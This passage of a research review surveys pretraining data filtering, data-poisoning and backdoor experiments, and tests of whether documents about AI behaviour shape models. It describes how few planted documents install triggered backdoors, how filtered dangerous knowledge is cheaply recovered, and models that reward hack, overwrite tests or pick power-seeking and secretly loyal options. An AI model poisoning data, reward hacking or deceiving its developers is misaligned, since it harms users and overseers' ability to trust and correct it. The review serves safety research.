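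The safety verdicts in the last row come from Li, Tang and colleagues' own method. After every short stretch of text, they insert a label marking it as safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, they also add the token that normally marks the end of a document, although the rest of the document still follows. The model learns to judge its own writing as it goes and to stop when it judges the text unsafe. It kept an accuracy of 75% on permitted questions. They also tried the method on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, where it lowered the success of several attacks, including benign fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning used the same verdicts, so pretraining may not account for all of the effect. The method also leaves the forbidden knowledge in place. The model can still work out which drug causes heart failure, and only the habit of stopping prevents it from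 answering. For technical knowledge such as how to make a biological weapon, developers may prefer a model that can't work out the answer at all.

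## Filtering out dangerous knowledge: language models and protein models

Removing a fact from a corpus is different from removing a habit. A model trained on a corpus without insults still learns the words needed to make one, so a few examples may be enough to bring the tendency out. But if a corpus never mentions the four-digit code of a certain safe, a model trained on it has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing the code. Fine-tuning on mathematics or polite conversation won't improve those odds, because that data doesn't contain the code either.

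Most knowledge falls somewhere in between, because other facts partly imply it. In the world of imaginary drugs, models inferred forbidden answers from permitted ones. A filter for dangerous knowledge therefore has to remove the dangerous facts and much of the text from which a model could infer them, ideally while keeping the rest of biology and chemistry.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this distinction to explain why their own filtered models were hard to retrain, while the filtered models they tested from Maini and colleagues did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests need no precise knowledge, while scientific facts come from a small subset of documents that a developer can find and delete. This explanation fits the evidence fairly well, although the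 two sets of models also differ in size and corpus and were tested differently.

### Deleting biology documents from a language model's corpus

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. They aimed to filter out biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning facts about virology, genetic techniques and bioweapons that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to what a weapon-maker would need.

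The filter has two stages. First, a keyword search flags every document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist. It flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. A small classifier then checks the flagged documents and clears those that look like ordinary science. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The researchers preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. In the strong version of the filter, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keyword search flagged. In the weak version, they used the classifier only on the midtraining data, where it judged nearly half of the flagged documents harmless and cut the share deleted to 5.0%. This suggests that the keyword search presumably deleted a lot of harmless pretraining text in both versions.

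The standard test of the models' dangerous knowledge, WMDP-Bio, has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers trained the unfiltered model just far enough to reach 50%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. They also used a completion test, which never shows the model the options side by side and requires it to give the right answer a higher probability than each wrong one. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second test, with no apparent loss of general knowledge or common sense.

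The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a post-training method that changes a finished model's internal activations on harmful text so that they no longer resemble the originals, while preserving its activations on harmless text. Before any tampering, the two approaches worked about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on the completion test.

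After benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which has nothing to do with biothreats, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, as one would expect if it had only blocked access to knowledge that was still in the parameters. The filtered models' scores did not change. If the unfiltered model's score also held steady, the persistence ratio for filtering is about 1.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on scientific text about the removed subject. The filtered models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the post-training safeguards withstood. Resistance here means slow learning, since any model will eventually learn from text that contains the answers.

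The researchers also tried to improve on deletion by adding false documents about biothreats to the midtraining data. This may have slowed relearning slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions, apparently undoing some of the filter's benefit. The researchers suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess.

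### When the prompt contains the answer

A user can supply a missing fact without any training by putting a document in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models those questions with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, so they could still use information from a passage even though they lacked the facts themselves.

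Models with circuit breaking tended to fail even when the prompt contained the answer, because the method disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, wherever the text comes from. Circuit breaking therefore complements filtering, and combining them also improved resistance to some other attacks. But no combination withstood an attack in which the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the subject and then also supplied the abstract.

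This is a serious limitation for an AI agent that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the documents without the model, so the model may not add much in such cases. That seems right for looking up a single fact, but it is less convincing when the hard part is combining many documents, which a capable model could do much faster than a novice.

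### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, described a similar experiment at Anthropic covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one with and one without the text that a classifier had marked as harmful. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance. Performance on general knowledge, programming and prose did not drop significantly.

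By that measure, about two thirds of the models' dangerous knowledge remained. The experiment may have been a poor test of how much a filter can remove, since the unfiltered model knew little. Chen and colleagues also chose a threshold that preserved harmless abilities. They did not test fine-tuning, so the result is evidence about what filtering prevents, but not about how long the effect lasts.

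Their work on classifiers shows that evaluating only the classifier can lead a developer to choose the wrong filter. A large model that followed written instructions was the best at spotting harmful text in machine-written test documents. But when the team used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's accuracy on the dangerous questions. The researchers think real web documents may differ too much from the test documents.

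### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even if only one sentence in an article about indoor farming mentions a disease. Models can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from short phrases scattered through English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore trained a classifier to mark individual tokens. They either left the marked tokens visible but excluded them from the loss, or replaced them with a placeholder so that the model never saw them.

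They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents for the same loss of medical ability. They also trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models. To predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model, an ordinary model would need only about 1/30 of the training compute with document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 with token replacement.

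The direction of the result is much clearer than its size. If training text grew in proportion to model size, as is usual, their largest model used somewhat under 1,000 times as much computing as their smallest. The unfiltered model that would match the filtered one is therefore presumably smaller than any they trained, so the 7,000 figure depends on extending a trend line.

Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford also instruction-tuned their largest models. The filtered models still scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine. Their answers to open questions were often nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The effect of filtering therefore survived at least a light form of ordinary post-training.

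The advantage over post-training methods was smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's internal representations of a subject towards random noise. They then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. Compared with the unlearned model, the models needed:

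| Filtering method | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
| Whole documents deleted | 1.5 times |
| Medical tokens excluded from the loss | 3 times |
| Medical tokens replaced with a placeholder | 13 times |

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its pretraining data. They trained the models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The token-replacement model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

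Rathi and Radford try to reconcile this with the finding that some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify. They argue that the model only has to detect unfamiliar material in a question, which is easier than recognizing when familiar words form an insult. In support of this, their filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to discuss one and refuse the other would need to leave more medical text in the corpus.

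They expect similar results from filtering out stories about misaligned AI, but their medical experiments are weak evidence for this because such filtering would target a disposition rather than knowledge. They also warn that the benefits of scale could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that any filter misses.

### Protein models trained without viruses

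Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids instead of words. It learns to fill in hidden amino acids, and scientists can use it to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release such models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes justified these releases by citing filtered training data.

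Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. They trained some models on the full collection of proteins and others on versions without various groups of viral proteins. The broadest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins and deleted 4.8% of the entries.

Filtering mainly hurt predictions about viral proteins, and the loss grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed from the training data. For non-viral proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the viral correlation by 0.124. The filtered models still improved on viral proteins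 as they grew, but they missed most of the gain that the unfiltered models made.

One family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss on viral proteins in the largest filtered model. The unfiltered models had predicted this family best, so filtering had more predictive ability to remove. For several other families, the researchers could not be confident that filtering had worsened mutation prediction at all.

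Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then brought the filtered models back to the level of the unfiltered ones. The computing cost $47 to $79 for the largest model and less for the smaller ones. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but by far less than they improved on viral ones. The AI company Scale and several research partners have separately reported that dangerous knowledge may persist in another filtered biological model, Evo 2, and that common techniques can recover it.

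The study could underestimate or overestimate the effort needed to recover the filtered knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the model family's original developers did. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped, so a longer run would probably have left more to recover. On the other hand, they tried only one kind of attack, and another may take less effort.

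### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in another

The cost of computing explains little of the disagreement. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the full fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, so the language model that resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning was no more expensive to retrain than the protein model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that extra training steps cost an attacker very little, but argue that the real obstacle is obtaining good data. The biothreat datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

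For protein models, that obstacle mostly disappears because public databases already hold most of the relevant sequences, which is why Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting data out of their estimate. Their result is compatible with the idea that someone has to supply the missing knowledge again, since in this case it was easy to supply. Filtering protects much better when the removed data is secret than when anyone can download it.

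The domains also differ in size and in how clearly they are defined. Databases label which proteins are viral, and viral proteins made up under 5% of the collection, so a single dataset can restore nearly everything the filter removed. Dangerous biology has no clear boundary, and its facts are spread across many kinds of documents, so an attacker with one set of papers may restore only some of them. This also makes the filter harder to design, because the documents it keeps may still contain or imply some of the dangerous facts.

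Related data seem to make up for filtered data more in language models than in protein models. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the protein model got worse mainly on those families, so the remaining viral proteins did little to compensate. Ordinary biology texts contain much of the vocabulary and many of the principles behind dangerous biology, which may be one reason Anthropic's filter removed only a third of its language model's dangerous knowledge.

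The choice of measurement may matter most of all. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. They deleted the most medical 20% of the text and counted how much fine-tuning on medical papers a filtered model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. For the largest model, it took only 100,000 tokens:

| What the filter removed | Measure | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of earlier training tokens |
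|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat documents (6.9-billion-parameter language model) | Accuracy on questions | Up to 305 million | 0.06% |
| Medical documents (1-billion-parameter language model) | Loss on medical papers | 0.1 million | 0.0005% |
| Viral proteins (3-billion-parameter protein model) | Loss on viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion | 0.4% |

The protein model's tokens are amino acids, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the protein model needed the most fine-tuning of the three, although it is supposed to be evidence that filtering is fragile.

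A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, can teach a model how medical papers are worded and organised but can't contain much of medicine. The quick recovery was therefore probably mostly a recovery of surface statistics. The unfiltered model also had no fine-tuning on medical papers. Part of what the filtered model gained was familiarity with a kind of document that neither model had been trained on intensively, and the same fine-tuning would have given the unfiltered model some of this too.

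Glarou and Jaggi slowed relearning by taking one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to raise the model's loss on some of the medical documents that had been filtered out. This effectively gives those documents a negative weight, which importance sampling never does. At 1 billion parameters, it raised the number of tokens needed to reach the same loss from about 100,000 with filtering alone to 2.09 million, which is still only 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. It also made the model somewhat worse at biology. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining raised the number only to 150,000.

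Measuring recovery as a share of pretraining can also create a disagreement about the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models recovered after fine-tuning on a smaller share of their pretraining budget, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share. But Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to recover after document filtering was nearly the same at every size, between 100,000 and 130,000. That number is a much smaller share of pretraining for larger models because their pretraining runs were longer.

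A persistence ratio avoids some of these problems because it requires giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same later training. One experiment by Maiwald and colleagues allows an estimate: they fine-tuned both 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model's average correlation on viral proteins was 0.141, about 0.116 below the unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.214, which closed 63% of that gap, but the unfiltered model also improved and finished 0.091 ahead, so the persistence ratio is about 0.8. When the fine-tuning data also included measurements of viral proteins, the final gap was 0.063 and the ratio about 0.5. A filtered model that had first trained on the removed sequences finished within 0.003 of the unfiltered one in both cases, so its ratio is close to zero.

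## Planted documents: when number matters more than share

The filters in the previous section deleted up to a fifth of a corpus, sometimes with little lasting effect. But research on data poisoning shows that adding a few hundred documents can change a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Data poisoning is a hostile form of synthetic insertion, in which someone plants documents in the training data to make a model behave in a way its developer doesn't want.

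Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, the trigger. The planted documents pair the trigger with the behaviour, and the rest of the corpus is clean.

### The first test through post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test of whether behaviours planted in pretraining outlast post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO to the models, using clean data chosen for helpfulness and safety.

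| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the contents of the prompt | Yes | Persisted |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Favouring one of two named things | No | Persisted |

Zhang and colleagues counted a behaviour as persistent if it differed measurably from that of a clean model, so even a small remaining difference would qualify. For most behaviours, they had only sample outputs from the base models, which are not enough to calculate a persistence ratio.

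After safety training, the trigger for the third behaviour still affected the model, which often broke down into incoherent text. The training therefore may not have removed the behaviour by covering harmful requests directly. Gibberish is much easier to learn than coherent answers to harmful requests, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write such answers in the first place.

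The gibberish habit also persisted when they cut the planted share to 0.001%, or about a million tokens. But every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given share always meant the same number of documents, and the experiment couldn't show which of the two mattered.

### About 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the gibberish habit.

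Planting 100 documents was not enough, but planting 250 worked at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, and this 22-fold difference in share had little effect on the result.

Larger models might learn more from each document, which would offset the extra clean text. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning. To check the effect of clean text alone, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount, and the number of planted documents still determined the outcome.

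They found much the same in fine-tuning. For one model, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of planted examples needed to instil a habit. The formula they fitted to those runs implies that the larger set needs only about five more planted examples.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. The finding is not evidence that 250 documents could teach a model something complicated.

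### Why reasoning from proportions fails here

In the mixture formula, a source's influence depends on both its share of the data and how strongly the context indicates that source. A rare trigger appears almost only in the planted documents, so the rest of the corpus has little effect on what the model predicts after it. This is how 250 documents can matter among 260 billion tokens, even though a developer used to thinking about mixtures would expect their effect to disappear.

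Imagine a corpus of 100 million ordinary documents and 250 planted ones. The trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary document. The planted documents also answer a common question, which 10,000 ordinary documents answer differently. The planted documents then make up the following share of the relevant text:

| Context | 100 million ordinary documents | 1 billion ordinary documents |
|---|---|---|
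| After the trigger | 99.6% | 96% |
| After the common question | 2.4% | 0.25% |

Ten times as much ordinary text barely affects the prediction after the trigger, but it cuts the planted documents' influence on the common question to a tenth.

The formula doesn't explain why 250 documents worked and 100 didn't, since an ideal predictor would need only a handful. The threshold presumably comes from gradient descent. Souly and colleagues suggest that a network needs a certain number of successive updates on planted text before it learns the habit.

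The network also has to be flexible enough to treat the trigger as a separate case. The single-number model from the section on theory couldn't do this, because it makes the same prediction in every context. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines memorization capacity, a measure of how vulnerable a learning problem is to backdoors, and shows that in some problems no backdoor can succeed.

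In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a small classification model exactly. If the planted share falls a hundredfold, a linear classifier needs a trigger signal ten times as strong to learn the backdoor equally well. A classifier that learns its own features needs a signal only about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs falls in proportion to the square of the planted share, so a small share barely affects it. The model explains only part of what Souly and colleagues saw, because the share still matters somewhat.

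Share also matters for a model's performance on ordinary text. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), corrupting a share ε of the training tokens makes a model worse at predicting clean text by roughly C × ε^a, where the exponent a depends on model size and training time. Loss on held-out text, the usual check, therefore reflects damage that depends on share, but it would probably not reveal 250 documents with a rare trigger.

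### Preferences without a trigger

A general preference has no trigger to set it apart, so the formula predicts that share should matter more. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found this in *Phantom Transfer* when they fine-tuned a model to have a general liking for a chosen subject. In their tests, 2,000 planted examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

The results of Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, look different at first. They planted answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another, in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each model read about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of planted tokens can be worked out from the share:

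| Planted tokens | Share | Model size | Increase in preference for the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 million | 0.01% | 65 million | 9.5 points |
| 0.28 million | 0.001% | 709 million | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 0.1% | 65 million | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 0.01% | 709 million | 17.6 points |

Similar numbers of planted tokens had similar effects even when their shares of the data differed tenfold. Model size also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of share. Still, the result makes sense if few ordinary documents compare the same two companies on the same point. A question about that comparison would then be linked to the planted documents almost as specifically as a trigger would.

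These preferences mostly faded during supervised fine-tuning. With a planted share of 0.1%, the persistence ratio was 0.40 in the smallest model, 0.04 at 709 million parameters and 0.14 at 1.3 billion. The test format changed between the two measurements, which may account for some of the drop. Zhang and colleagues used similar comparisons and reported that the preference persisted, but under their definition, even a small remaining preference would count as persistence.

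### When clean data strengthens a planted habit

So far, extra clean data has had little effect on a triggered habit, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which it made the habit much stronger.

Models can sometimes acquire a trait from another model's output even when the text seems unrelated to it. In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and the prompts for them all shared a marker. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists without the marker, the model answered 72% of marked prompts in German and none of the others.

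Longer training doesn't explain the change. The same number of training steps on the planted lists alone had no effect, and training on twenty times as many planted lists produced German in at most 4% of answers. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were planted and disappeared when all or none were.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the planted lists, the task and the marker always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to attribute the trait to the task, because that requires a smaller change to the model, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve the task. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the marker as the better explanation. The strength of the habit is then

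strength = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the marker, respectively. With 5,000 planted examples and the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength is 0.03 with no clean data. It rises to 0.63 with 5,000 closely matching clean examples and to 0.76 with 100,000. The upper limit, 1/(1 + c/n_p), depends on the number of planted examples, not on their share.

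If the clean data is unrelated to the planted data, q is zero and the strength stays at 0.03. This fits the number-list experiment, in which general instruction data had no effect when it replaced the clean lists.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier trained on data in which the researchers had mislabelled some marked digits. The classifier gave the wrong label to 10% of marked digits of other kinds. This rose to 61% when the researchers added unmarked, correctly labelled versions of the mislabelled digits. Adding the same number of other digits instead lowered it to 6%.

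A third experiment tested behavior closer to what safety researchers worry about. Its planted examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for a task under a system prompt that asked it to. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of unrelated questions before training and 6.7% after training on these examples alone. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt but stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary one. A developer who tested the planted examples by training on them alone would have seen little reason for concern.

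Clean data doesn't always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it made no difference, weakened the planted behaviour or confined it to the trigger. In their own language experiments, they only fine-tuned models with 4 billion or 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows how far their results apply to pretraining. A pretraining corpus contains ordinary text of most kinds, so it may already provide much of the necessary contrast.

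### Lasting but narrow

Clean text can weaken a planted habit when it comes after the planted documents. Souly and colleagues taught an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the habit weakened slowly. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, further training on 100,000 clean examples removed a planted habit almost completely.

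Training against the habit worked much faster. After 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, the 6.9-billion-parameter model almost never switched language after the trigger.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included reinforcement learning in the later training, which Zhang and colleagues had not. After supervised fine-tuning, the most persistent planted habit appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 92% of triggered prompts. The figure was 91% after DPO and 93% after reinforcement learning. The habit was stronger in larger models, whereas the preferences Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models.

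We can infer little from this persistence about how broad the habits were. Without the trigger, the models that Zhang and colleagues had trained to write gibberish were indistinguishable from clean ones, and the habit in Hu and colleagues' experiment almost never appeared. The language-switching model at first also responded to some strings that resembled its trigger. Further clean training quickly narrowed the habit by correcting those mistakes, while the real trigger kept working.

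These habits last even though they are shallow, because clean post-training rarely includes the trigger and so does little to change the model's response to it. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that can't be reduced to a memorised string would last as well. Honesty, for example, has to show up in response to ordinary prompts with no rare trigger, where any added documents compete with the rest of the corpus. The success of 250 documents with a trigger is therefore weak evidence that 250 stories about honest AI systems would make a model honest.

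## Documents about AI behaviour in a 6.9-billion-parameter model

The text used to train language models includes a lot about artificial intelligence, such as novels in which computers turn on their makers and technical papers about how an AI system might deceive its developers. Developers then tell the finished model that it is an AI assistant. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, the model will tend to behave like the AI systems described in that text, so warnings about hostile AI could help to produce it. Misalignment here means conduct that developers and users don't want, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Tice and colleagues, who ran the main controlled test, credit the hypothesis to a 2025 essay by the researcher Alex Turner.

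### Anthropic's documents about reward hacking

In early 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on descriptions of a behaviour is enough to change how it behaves (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task, for example by overwriting a test so that broken code passes. The researchers used a language model to write two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude, one in which it reward hacks whenever it can and one in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it.

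The researchers continued the training of several base models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. These are the rates of reward hacking in the two most capable models:

| Base model | No added documents | Claude always cheats | Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, a small Claude model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

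They then gave the Haiku models several kinds of post-training. The versions that resembled Anthropic's production training removed nearly all of the increase in deception and in overwriting tests, which were the worst behaviours. A slight increase in ordinary reward hacking remained after every version, though some of these differences may be due to chance. More of the effects survived reinforcement learning than supervised fine-tuning. Hu, Wright and colleagues think this is because the model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning supplies answers from outside. They tested the two methods separately and expect that using both in sequence would remove more of the effects.

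Another experiment suggests that the documents can have a hidden effect. After supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness alone, the models rarely reasoned about maximising reward, whichever documents they had been trained on. The researchers then trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. All the models cheated more, but those trained on documents about a cheating Claude also reasoned about reward far more often than the others. A test right after supervised fine-tuning would have missed this difference, as in the music experiments by Feng and colleagues.

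### The objection that post-training matters more

If the hypothesis is true, people who write about hostile AI could be making hostile AI more likely. Critics have made this argument to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which an AI system deceives its developers. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

The group considers pretraining a "minority influence" on a model's values. Its main evidence is that Claude 4, then a current model, behaved mostly like the helpful assistant its developers had trained and not like a film villain. Unintended behaviour, such as flattering users, came more often from what post-training had rewarded than from the corpus. The group also expects post-training to matter more over time, because developers are devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement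 learning on hard problems. That training could make a model pursue success by any means, regardless of its pretraining data. The group admits that it has no formal argument linking the share of computing power to the share of influence on values.

There are two fair objections to treating Anthropic's experiment as evidence about ordinary pretraining. First, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained on the documents all at once at the end, which makes them far more prominent than the same text scattered through a corpus. They list this as a limitation. Second, fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect.

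The AI Futures Project adds that the hypothesis would be good news if true, because developers could then improve a model by giving it a million stories about well-behaved AI systems. Tice and colleagues tried almost exactly that, with documents spread throughout pretraining.

### Four corpora and 4,174 questions

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each had 500 billion tokens of pretraining on web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. The models differed in what they read about AI:

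- The unfiltered model read whatever the web text contained.
- The filtered model read a corpus with most text about AI removed.
- A third model read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems choose harmful actions, at about 1% of the tokens.
- A fourth read the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of synthetic documents in which AI systems choose well.

A keyword filter removed any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, or a technical term such as "large language model". It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents. They designed it to miss as little as possible, so it also removed plenty of harmless text, such as a news report about a public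 meeting on military ethics. The filtered model therefore knew less about AI in general, not just hostile AI.

For the test, the researchers had a language model write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is harmful but would give the AI system some advantage, such as more power or less oversight. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the system's own.

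The researchers drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts, including the whole of *AI 2027*. For each of these questions, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind, in which an AI system faces a similar situation. The documents included news stories, research papers and film summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The researchers asked every question in eight ways, using four layouts and both orders of the two options.

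### Results before post-training

The base models chose the harmful action this often:

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Comparing the first two rows is the most direct test of the original hypothesis, because it concerns the amount of AI-related text that the web naturally contains. Removing that text reduced harmful choices, but adding aligned documents reduced them much more, even though all the hostile text was still in the corpus. Doing both lowered the rate of harmful choices on article questions to 4%.

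A model that guessed on these questions would score 50%, as would one that always chose the first option, because every question appeared in both orders. The unfiltered model's 45% therefore doesn't have to mean that it favoured harmful actions. A model that guessed on 80% of the questions and chose the harmful action on only a quarter of the rest would also score 45%. The unfiltered model did have the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position, so some of the improvement from the aligned documents may come from learning to tell the two options apart.

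Adding misaligned documents only at the very end of base-model training raised harmful choices to 74% on article questions and 68% on textbook questions. Both figures are far above chance, so guessing can't explain all the results, and the documents can shift a model's choices in either direction.

It is unclear whether that is a disposition. Very few ordinary documents show an AI system weighing two actions like these, so even a perfect predictor of the training mixture would make the same choices as the AI systems in the synthetic documents. The results on the textbook questions show that the models had not simply memorised answers to particular scenarios. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both sets cover topics such as deception and seeking power.

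### What survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO. The post-training results quoted earlier, 34% for the unfiltered model and 9% for the one trained with aligned documents, were measured with a prompt that asked for good behaviour.

A fairer persistence ratio is possible with a different prompt. The base models' prompts began by stating that the model was an artificial intelligence, and one of the system prompts used after post-training was simply "You are an AI assistant." These are close enough for a reasonable comparison. The table also includes models that read the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training after it. Each ratio compares the model with the unfiltered one on article questions:

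| Model | Base model | After post-training | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | – |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 0.70 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 0.81 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 0.54 |
| Aligned documents at the end only | 0.9% | 14.4% | 0.61 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | −2.3 |
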